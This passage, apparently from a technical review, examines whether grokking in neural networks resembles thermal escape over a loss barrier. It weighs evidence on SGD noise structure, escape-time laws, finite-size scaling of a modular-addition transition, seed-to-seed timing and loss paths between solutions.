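In real networks, the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, measured the covariance of single-example gradients in small image classifiers. Its rank was 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, so most directions had almost no noise. The strength of the noise varied greatly among the remaining directions.

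Minibatch noise can be confined to a few directions in weight space partly because the covariance of the $n$ training examples' gradients has rank at most $n-1$. A transformer with 200,000 weights and 3,830 training pairs, roughly the size of Nanda and colleagues', can have minibatch noise in at most 1.9% of directions.

Chaudhari and Soatto prove, under assumptions about the steady state, that the distribution of weights under SGD settles to one proportional to $e^{-L/T}$ only if the noise is isotropic. Otherwise it settles to one proportional to $e^{-\Phi/T}$ for some other function $\Phi$, and the most likely weights need not be at a minimum of the loss. In their two-weight example, from a 2015 paper by Noh and Lee, strong circulation kept the weights orbiting a saddle point.

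They also looked for circulation in a small network trained for 100,000 epochs on shrunken images of digits. Independent random steps would contain all frequencies equally, but the recorded steps had distinct slow components, and the weights stayed correlated over long stretches of training. They take this as a sign that the weights move in closed loops. But slow drift along nearly flat directions would produce much the same pattern, and the gradient was still shrinking during the run, so the weights may not have settled. This evidence for loops is much weaker than the evidence for uneven noise.

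### Comparing fluctuations with responses

Physicists can measure a temperature without knowing anything about the noise. In a valley of curvature $a$, a weight in equilibrium fluctuates with variance $T/a$, and a small constant push $h$ moves its average position by $h/a$. Dividing the variance by the shift per unit of push gives $T$. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem extends this to every time interval. If $C(t)$ is the correlation between fluctuations a time $t$ apart, and $\chi(t)$ is the average shift per unit of push after time $t$, then

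$$\chi(t) = \frac{C(0)-C(t)}{T} .$$

A plot of $\chi$ against $C$ is therefore a straight line with slope $-1/T$. A bent line means that fast and slow motions have different temperatures.

Mignacco and Urbani (2021) applied this test in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* to a single-layer classifier that separates two clouds of points. Its training can be calculated exactly when the points have very many dimensions. When the clouds overlapped too much for the classifier to fit every example, the plot was a straight line, so SGD had one well-defined temperature, which rose with the learning rate.

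This is the strongest evidence for treating minibatch noise as heat, but the test was lenient. The points in each cloud varied equally in all directions, which makes even noise more likely. The correlation and response were also averaged over all the weights, which would hide differences in temperature between weights.

Mignacco and Urbani found that the temperature was highest at intermediate batch sizes. They call this surprising, and it seems to contradict the $\eta/B$ rule. It probably happens because their update sums the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them. If each batch contains a fraction $b$ of the examples, the variance of the sum is proportional to $b(1-b)$, which is zero at $b=0$ and $b=1$ and largest in between. Averaging would give a variance proportional to $(1-b)/b$, which falls as batches grow.

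When the classifier could fit every example and had no weight decay, its temperature fell to zero along with the loss. But in a variant of SGD that keeps each example in the batch for a while, two copies that started with the same weights but were trained on different batches ended with different weights, and noisier runs ended in wider parts of the zero-loss region. Noise can therefore influence which memorizing state a network reaches, even if it is too weak to move the network afterwards.

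### Escape when the noise depends on the loss

In the two-example model, the noise variance is proportional to the loss. Mori and colleagues show that this holds more generally for squared error, and confirmed it experimentally. Each example's gradient is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. If the sizes of the errors are unrelated to the output gradients, and the average gradient is small, the noise variance in a direction of curvature $h$ is about $2hL$. The temperature is then

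$$T = \frac{\eta\,h\,L}{B} ,$$

which rises as the network climbs towards a saddle. In Kramers' law, the exponent is the barrier divided by a constant temperature. Here one has to add up $dL/T$ along the climb from the minimum, where the loss is $L_a$, to the saddle, where it is $L_b$:

$$\int_{L_a}^{L_b}\frac{B}{\eta h}\,\frac{dL}{L} = \frac{B}{\eta h}\ln\frac{L_b}{L_a} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{wait} \propto \Big(\frac{L_b}{L_a}\Big)^{B/\eta h} .$$

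This outline treats $h$ as constant and leaves out smaller corrections to the exponent. The wait therefore follows a power law instead of an exponential one.

For a barrier of height 0.01 and $B/\eta h = 5$, the factor is 32 if the loss at the minimum is 0.01. If that loss is 0.001, the factor is 161,000, and if it is 0.0001, about 10 billion. The Arrhenius law would give the same factor in all three cases. The better a network has fitted its training data, the harder it is for minibatch noise to dislodge it, so a memorizing state is a particularly bad place from which to expect an escape. (Most grokking experiments use cross-entropy, for which the noise also fades as the fit improves, but not by this formula.)

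Chaudhari and Soatto instead treat the noise as nearly independent of the weights, because its strengths in different directions looked almost identical at 20%, 40% and 100% of training. But the strengths span so many orders of magnitude that a severalfold change could be hard to see.

The exponent $B/\eta h$ also implies that SGD strongly favors flat minima. If the loss doubles on the way to the saddle, reducing the valley's curvature tenfold raises the factor from $2^5 = 32$ to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. With ordinary heat, curvature affects only the prefactor, so the same change would lengthen the wait about threefold. Huang and Deng likewise argue that SGD tends to leave sharp minima because its noise aligns with the curvature. Whether this helps a network grok depends on which state is flatter, and Acharya and Dhakal's measurements conflict with the wide-valley picture on that point.

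A higher learning rate does not always speed up escape. In a simple quadratic landscape, *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) found the fastest escape at an intermediate rate, whereas the Arrhenius law predicts that escape speeds up whenever the rate increases. Suppose a weight $w$ starts near a maximum of the average loss at $w=0$, where half the examples have curvature 1 and half have −1.2. Each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta$ or $1+1.2\eta$. Typical growth is fastest at $\eta \approx 0.083$. Above $\eta \approx 0.167$, the product of the two factors is below 1, so $w$ typically shrinks back toward the maximum. Because the noise is proportional to $w$, it fades as the weight nears zero and cannot push it away as heat would.

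### One-way jumps between ranks

A deep linear network that has lost a feature can get stuck in a similar way. As in Ersoy and Wiesner's sparse-data run, weight decay shrinks the feature's strength $s$ in each of the three layers at a rate of $\lambda s$, while the data strengthen it at a rate of only $c\,s^2$, where $c$ is the correlation between the feature's input and output in the current batch. Minibatch noise changes $c$, so its effect on $s$ is proportional to $s^2$ and fades faster than the effect of weight decay as $s$ shrinks. Once $s$ is below $\lambda/c$ for every possible batch, it shrinks at every step. Langevin noise would act on $s$ directly, so it could always bring the feature back.

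Wang and Jacot proved a theorem of this kind for regularized linear networks with at least three layers. If weight decay and the learning rate are small enough, SGD that comes close to the solutions of some rank or lower never moves to a higher rank. From any starting point, it eventually gets close to the solutions of rank 1 or lower. In the long run, SGD therefore never visits higher-rank solutions, even if they have the lowest loss, whereas a distribution proportional to $e^{-L/T}$ gives every solution some probability.

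Wang and Jacot's experiment resembles grokking more closely than an upward jump does. A three-layer network learned a 2 × 2 matrix from three of its entries, 1, 0.25 and 1. The simplest completion has rank 1 and puts 4 in the missing place, but gradient descent nearly always fits the known entries with a rank-2 matrix. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a weight decay of 0.1, SGD jumped to rank 1 at around step 2,000. Wang and Jacot also copied the network at various points and trained the copies with a much smaller learning rate and weight decay. Only the copies made after the jump got the missing entry right.

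In this example, noise makes a network jump from an overly complex fit to one that generalizes, but the jump can take extremely long to occur. The proof requires SGD to draw entries from the same few columns many times in a row, which ordinary shuffled epochs may rule out.

Ersoy and Wiesner reported escapes to higher rank in the same kind of network. They list Wang and Jacot's paper in their references but do not discuss it. The theorem does not formally cover their runs. It assumes that each step uses one entry of a matrix, although Wang and Jacot expect the no-return part to hold for squared error in general. It also limits the learning rate to about $10^{-14}$ for Ersoy and Wiesner's network at a regularization strength of 0.32, and they used 0.08. Wang and Jacot also far exceeded the limit in their own experiments.

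But the mechanism doesn't depend on such tiny steps. At a regularization strength of 0.32, a feature of strength 0.01 grows only if its correlation in a batch exceeds 32. In Ersoy and Wiesner's data, the weaker feature's correlation averages 0.8 and should vary by only about 0.16 between batches of 64. If their starting network had lost the feature, minibatch noise could not have restored it in this way.

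This calculation leaves out interactions with the stronger feature, so it does not prove that the reported escapes were impossible. The saved starting weights would help settle this. A remaining strength of about 0.45 per layer would put the network at the saddle, where it could go either way, while a strength near zero would mean that something other than this noise brought the feature back.

### Irreversible steps

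Training breaks time-reversal symmetry even without noise. For a weight $x$ with loss $\tfrac12 ax^2$, a step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta a$. A step back, with the sign of the learning rate reversed, multiplies it by $1+\eta a$, so the weight ends up at $(1-\eta^2a^2)\,x$ instead of $x$.

Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, show that four ways of measuring this irreversibility agree when steps are small. They also derive its effect on training. On average, SGD behaves as if its loss were

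$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\Big(|\nabla L|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,C}{B}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}\,C$ is the total variance of the single-example gradients. The last term steers the weights towards places where the noise is weak. A heat bath at one temperature has no such effect. The learning rate also multiplies the pull of the gradient as well as the noise, which is another reason why Ziyin and colleagues consider it misleading to call it a temperature.

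In one experiment, a small transformer was trained with Adam to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, and then its learning rate was raised or lowered fivefold. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, the opposite of what happened in a linear model. This fits the theory behind the experiment, but the rate was changed after at most 1,000 steps. If the transformer was still learning at that point, the higher rate may simply have brought it closer to a solution, where gradients are smaller.

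Ohzeki explains that a method which rescales gradients, as Adam does, can still settle to a distribution proportional to $e^{-L/T}$, but only if the noise matches the rescaling and the drift includes an extra correction. Standard Adam has neither, so it can produce circulating flows. This agrees with Dong's finding that no ordinary source of training noise met the requirements for heat.

### Temperature as a summary of training noise

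A temperature can still be a useful description of training. Musso (2020), in *Stochastic gradient descent with random learning rate*, includes momentum, which carries over part of each update to the next:

$$T = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2B\,(1-\mu)} .$$

A momentum $\mu$ of 0.9 thus raises the temperature tenfold. On handwritten digits and at small learning rates, runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and momenta behaved alike if they had the same temperature. This was true throughout training, not only at the end, so the temperature was useful even without equilibrium, which Musso advises against assuming. Runs with the same temperature did not always behave alike, however. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a constant learning rate gave worse test accuracy than a randomly varying one with the same average, although the formula assigns both the same temperature.

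Equilibrium formulas are most likely to hold when a model cannot fit all its data, because the noise then persists and training can reach a steady state, as in Mignacco and Urbani's overlapping clouds. Ersoy and Wiesner's linear network also could not fit its data exactly. Once a network has memorized its training set, the noise is much weaker and changes with the loss and the weight decay. So even if the Arrhenius law correctly described escapes in the linear network, it would not predict the delay before a network groks.

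## Whether there is a barrier to cross

A barrier could trap a memorizing network even if minibatch noise is nothing like thermal noise. In full-batch runs like Gromov's, the training loss fell almost steadily, so these runs evidently met no substantial barrier, but other memorizing states could still trap a network.

### Marks of a first-order transition

Near a first-order threshold, two states are almost equally stable, and identical systems can end up in either. If training behaves this way, repeating a run with many random seeds at a single setting and plotting the final order parameter should show two clusters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports such clusters in models trained to add and then tested on longer numbers. Clusters can also appear without a barrier. If every run makes the same sudden jump at a slightly different time, measuring them all at the same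 point in training will find some runs before the jump and some after it.

Hysteresis is harder to fake. One would let a network settle, raise the weight decay in small steps, lower it again, and check whether the network switches states at the same value in both directions. A network that merely drifts slowly will also lag behind, so the sweep has to be repeated at lower speeds. A lag due to drift should shrink in step with the speed, while a barrier keeps the two switching points apart until the network has time to cross it. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, describe hysteresis in a sweep of this kind, but at the onset of learning, where strong regularization leaves a network with no useful features at all. That is not a change from memorizing to generalizing. (The body of the paper assigns the first-order transition to networks with two or more hidden layers. The abstract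 has it the other way round.)

Escape over a barrier should also produce exponentially distributed waits, though usually only after a lag. In simulations of a magnet, *Approaching equilibrium and the distribution of clusters* (2007) found that the nucleation rate became constant long after the magnetization and energy had settled. *Nucleation times in the 2D Ising model* therefore ignores all events before some time $t_0$, finds the time $t'$ by which half of the remaining events have happened, and sets

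$$\tau = \frac{t'-t_0}{\ln 2}.$$

If half of the runs still on the plateau at step 5,000 grok by step 6,000, then $\tau$ is about 1,440 steps. If the wait is memoryless, a later $t_0$ should give the same $\tau$.

Nucleation also has a critical size. In the particle model of *Homogeneous nucleation for two-dimensional Kawasaki dynamics* (2024), small droplets form and dissolve many times before one grows large enough to trigger the change. One could test for a critical size in neural networks by copying a finished circuit into a memorizing network at various strengths and continuing training. If there is a barrier, weak copies would fade and strong ones would grow. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the measure of the useful frequencies improved steadily, so nothing there looks like repeated failure.

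The last sign is the effect of size. A true phase transition gets sharper as the system grows. In large systems the nucleation rate also rises in proportion to size, as *The uphill turtle race* explains, because a droplet can start in more places. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, doubling a network's width shortened the time to grok by a factor of only about 1.2. If each neuron were an independent nucleation site, the factor should be 2. This comparison is loose, since extra neurons also change how the whole network trains.

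### A finite-size test on modular addition

Bi and colleagues made the most careful test for sharpening. They measured size by the group order $p$, which for modular addition is the modulus. Unlike widening the network, raising $p$ enlarges the task without changing the model. They trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW for up to 40,000 steps, using 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten training fractions from 15% to 80%, and 50 seeds for every combination. A second sweep covered six primes up to 397 and fractions from 36% to 46%.

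The order parameter $m$ is the spectral contrast described earlier, which grows as the variance of the activations concentrates in five leading directions. As the training fraction increases, $m$ rises, more steeply for larger primes.

To locate the transition, they used a version of the Binder cumulant,

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets are averages over seeds. Ten seeds are enough to show how it behaves.

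| Values of $m$ | $U$ |
|---|---|
| all ten equal | 0.67 |
| nine at 10, one at 1 | 0.63 |
| five at 10, five at 1 | 0.35 |
| one at 10, nine at 1 | −1.81 |

In a magnet, $U$ goes from 0 in the disordered phase to 2/3 in the ordered phase, and the change is steeper in larger magnets. At the transition, $U$ hardly depends on size, so the curves for different sizes cross there. The spectral contrast lacks a magnet's symmetry between up and down, so Bi and colleagues rely on the crossings rather than the values 0 and 2/3.

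The curves crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the first sweep, with a spread of 0.057, and near 0.418 in the second, with a spread of 0.019. The crossing point did not drift significantly with size in either sweep. The spreads somewhat understate the scatter because they exclude stray crossings outside the dominant branch.

A smooth crossover can also look steep, but its fluctuations stop growing once the system is large enough. Bi and colleagues measured the variance of $m$ between seeds, found its peak for each prime, and fitted the peaks with both a power law in $p$ and a curve that levels off, $a(1-e^{-bp})$. The power law fit better by 11.4 points in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in score depends only on their errors. With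 one peak per prime, the 16.8-point difference means that the power law's squared error was about 16 times smaller.

The data clearly favour the power law over this particular levelling curve. But the levelling curve can grow at most in proportion to $p$, so the comparison would also favour the power law if the fluctuations first grew faster than that and then levelled off beyond $p=397$. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple form of crossover.

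They leave open whether the transition is first-order. If it is, $U$ should develop a negative minimum that deepens with size, and runs with different seeds should split into two clusters. In the first sweep, the minimum extrapolated to infinite $p$ was $0.001 \pm 0.157$. In the second, it was $-0.67 \pm 0.11$, and the two largest primes had negative minima. However, the runs formed a single cluster at every setting tested near the threshold.

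The two findings are compatible, because $U$ can be negative even when the values don't form two clusters. For an exponential distribution, which has a single peak, $U=-1$. The sign of $U$ also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 5 to every value in the last row of the table changes $U$ from −1.81 to 0.31 without changing how the seeds are grouped. The spectral contrast is zero when the five leading directions carry half the variance, and that point has no special significance. The negative minima are therefore weak evidence for a first-order transition, and the absence of two clusters outweighs them.

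All of these measurements are averages over the last 40 checkpoints of training, so they reveal little about the delay before generalization. The delay may even have affected them, because delays become very long near a critical amount of data, and a run that would have grokked at step 60,000 counts here as one that did not. The threshold also depends on the set-up, since Nanda and colleagues' network generalized from 30% of its table. A sharp threshold in the amount of data doesn't require an equilibrium transition, as Montanari and Wang showed with a single neuron.

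The training fraction may not be the right control variable. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, always keeping $a+b$ and $b+a$ on the same side of the split. Test accuracy stayed low in ten repetitions, although the same network grokked on an ordinary random half.

A random half contains at least one ordering of about 75% of the pairs, while a matched half contains only 50%. By this measure, Bi and colleagues' thresholds correspond to 63–66%. Tian and colleagues saw grokking gradually return as they lowered the share of matched pairs towards 70%, which corresponds to 65%. This agreement suggests that the threshold reflects how much of the task the training data reveal, though it may be a coincidence because the networks differ.

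### Grokking times across seeds

The small spread between seeds in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* is strong evidence against a purely memoryless wait, even with only five seeds per setting. Five exponentially distributed times would have a spread of 18% or less about once in 700 attempts, yet the spread was this small in all ten settings. However, the times are measured from the start of training, so a short random wait could follow a long predictable phase. With a typical spread of 8%, that wait could make up at most about 8% of the total time. Training was full-batch, so these runs show the effect of initialization but not of minibatch noise.

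In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights on minibatches of 16. On addition modulo 10, ten seeds made the transition between about epochs 320 and 760. Ten memoryless waits would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of all falling within so small a factor of each other. But this model's training accuracy was only briefly ahead of its test accuracy, so it hardly had a memorizing state to leave.

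Delays can vary moderately between seeds without a barrier. Truong and colleagues predict the delay from the shrinking weight norm, and they found that the fitted rate of shrinkage varied by 32% across 13 seeds at one setting. Since their predicted delay is inversely proportional to that rate, steady decay alone could make the delays vary by about a third.

Even an exponential tail would not prove that there is a barrier. The time to leave a saddle is $\tfrac{1}{\mu}\ln(1/\varepsilon_0)$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial displacement and $\mu$ its growth rate. If random initialization makes $\varepsilon_0$ smaller than some small $\delta$ with probability proportional to $\delta$, then

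$$P(t > s) \propto e^{-\mu s}$$

for large $s$, with no noise during training. If $\varepsilon_0$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.0001 and grows by 0.1% per step, the mean time is about 9,800 steps and the standard deviation about 1,100. That is a spread of 11%, within the range measured for grokking.

*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) derives exact distributions of the delay in a solvable model. In that model, the delay varies because the sampled training examples vary, and it does not depend on the starting weight if that weight is large enough. Changing only the order of the data, as in the paired experiment described earlier, would distinguish these cases from thermal escape.

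If the wait on the plateau is memoryless, earlier events there also should not affect how much longer it lasts. Lin and Wang (2026) tested this in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* by restarting training from saved states along the plateau and strengthening or weakening the weight decay for 500 epochs before restoring it. In one run, which fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600, changes made before epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect. After about epoch 5,500, stronger decay brought generalization forward and weaker decay delayed it, and larger changes shifted it more, even though test accuracy was still at chance when the changes were made.

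If the network were waiting to escape over a barrier, a pulse should matter only if the escape happened during it. An effect that persists for thousands of epochs suggests that progress accumulates. Training was full-batch, so minibatch noise could not have caused an escape. Lin and Wang selected runs with long plateaus and clean transitions for two of their three tasks, so their grokking times are not a representative sample.

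Ootani's other experiment varied the number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore only the rounding. Across 300 seeds, this turned 28 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures. Rounding errors are far too small to lift a network over a barrier, so training must have amplified them, as it would near a saddle or a dividing ridge. Runs stopped after at most 1,500 epochs, so some of the failures might have succeeded with more training.

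### Low-loss paths between solutions

A more direct approach is to measure the loss along a path. In 2018 Felix Draxler and colleagues published AutoNEB, a method that connects two trained networks with a chain of intermediate ones, as if joined by springs, and then adjusts the chain to lower its loss. They and others found paths of almost constant loss between separately trained image classifiers, which researchers had pictured in isolated valleys. This property is called mode connectivity. Networks along such a path make different predictions on test data, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out, so they are not just relabelled copies of each other.

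Tian and colleagues found similar paths for modular addition. The loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% along the paths between two separately trained transformers. Both transformers had already grokked, though, so the result does not show what lies between a memorizing network and a generalizing one. Tian and colleagues argue that these two kinds of network are connected within the region of low training loss, and that a network groks when it drifts into the part of that region where the test loss is also low.

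A flat path can still be hard to follow. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that the curvature of the loss rises towards the middle of such paths in image classifiers. Let $y$ be the position along the path and $\tfrac12 g(y)x^2$ the loss in a sideways direction $x$. Thermal noise spreads $x$ with variance $T/g$, and averaging over it gives an effective free energy of

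$$F(y) = \tfrac{T}{2}\ln g(y).$$

(Di Carlo and colleagues give $T\ln g$ because they drop the factor $\tfrac12$ when they take the derivative.) If the curvature doubles in 1,000 sideways directions, the barrier is $500\,T\ln 2$, or about 347 times the temperature, even though the loss along the path is flat.

When they started SGD partway along a path and kept it close to the path, it moved back towards the nearer end, faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. This is good evidence for an entropic force in those classifiers. They suggest that such barriers might keep generalizing networks away from overfitted solutions, but have not tested this. For grokking, the barrier would instead have to hold the network in the memorizing state. The barrier also could not explain a delay in full-batch training, because it is proportional to the temperature and disappears without noise.

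### Curvature around the plateau

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) describes grokking as escape from a metastable regime. Xu trained a two-layer transformer on six operations modulo 97, using three seeds for each operation, and the model grokked four of them. A single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variation in the attention weights over training. A random walk in many dimensions gives about 61%, which makes these values less striking, although they are statistically well above that baseline.

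The evidence for barriers comes from a quantity called the commutator defect. Xu takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeats this in the opposite order, and compares the results:

$$\mathcal D = \frac{|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}|}{|\eta g_A|\,|\eta g_B|}.$$

In the runs that grokked, $\mathcal D$ grew at least 500-fold, and it began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. On the two operations the network never learned, $\mathcal D$ grew less than 50-fold. Xu interprets the growth as curvature building up perpendicular to the training trajectory.

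The defect can grow without any change in curvature, because the denominator contains two gradients. Suppose that two batches have losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w-1.1)^2$. Then $\mathcal D = 0.1/(|w-1|\,|w-1.1|)$, which rises 55-fold, from 0.09 at $w=0$ to 5 at $w=0.9$, although both losses have constant curvature and no barrier. The defect may still be a useful early warning of grokking, but it doesn't measure the height of a barrier.

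Two of Xu's other experiments count against metastable escape. Xu gave the network repeated kicks, up to 500 times the size of a gradient step, either along the commutator direction or in random directions. None of the 27 runs generalized noticeably sooner. (Large Gaussian noise did shorten the delay in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, so the kind of disturbance may matter.)

The learning-rate sweep is more informative. With the batch size fixed at 512, the average time to grok fell from about 136,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003 to about 200 at 0.01. The product of steps and learning rate therefore only roughly halved, from 4.1 to 2. If temperature is proportional to learning rate, it varied by a factor of 333 across these runs. Under Kramers' law, the wait, measured as steps times learning rate, would change only twofold over that range if the barrier were about 0.7 times the lowest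 temperature. A barrier that low would not trap the network.

Xu also found that the two largest singular values of the attention matrices became nearly equal before grokking, and that one then dominated. This looks more like leaving a saddle point, where a small asymmetry grows, than climbing over a barrier.

### Barrier, saddle or narrow passage

A long plateau followed by a jump is compatible with all three. Experiments on a memorizing network could separate them.

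| Experiment | Barrier | Saddle | Narrow passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without noise | the network stays | it leaves after a finite time | it leaves only if the gradient leads through |
| Nudge it slightly towards the generalizing state | the nudge fades | the nudge grows | the nudge neither fades nor grows much |
| Measure the loss along the best path | rises, then falls | level, then falls | never rises |
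| Add noise | exponentially shorter wait | little change after departure begins | can help a random search or disrupt a steady drift |

The full-batch runs are consistent with a saddle or a passage that the gradient follows. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* favours a narrow channel, partly because the fractal dimension of the network's path fell to about 1 once the network had memorized its data. This dimension is 1 for a straight line and 2 for a random walk, so a network moving randomly within a metastable valley should have a value closer to 2. However, steady drift or movement out of a saddle would also give a value near 1.

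The mismatch between Ersoy and Wiesner's fitted and calculated barriers shows that waiting times are a poor substitute for measuring the path. A better test would be to run AutoNEB between a checkpoint from the middle of the plateau and the grokked network from the same run, with the weight-decay penalty included in the loss. If the loss never rises along the resulting path, no barrier separates those two networks. A rise would be weaker evidence, because AutoNEB might have missed a lower path. Nudging the checkpoint 1%, 5% and 20% of the way along the path and resuming training without noise could then show whether small displacements fade and, if they do, how large one must be before it grows.
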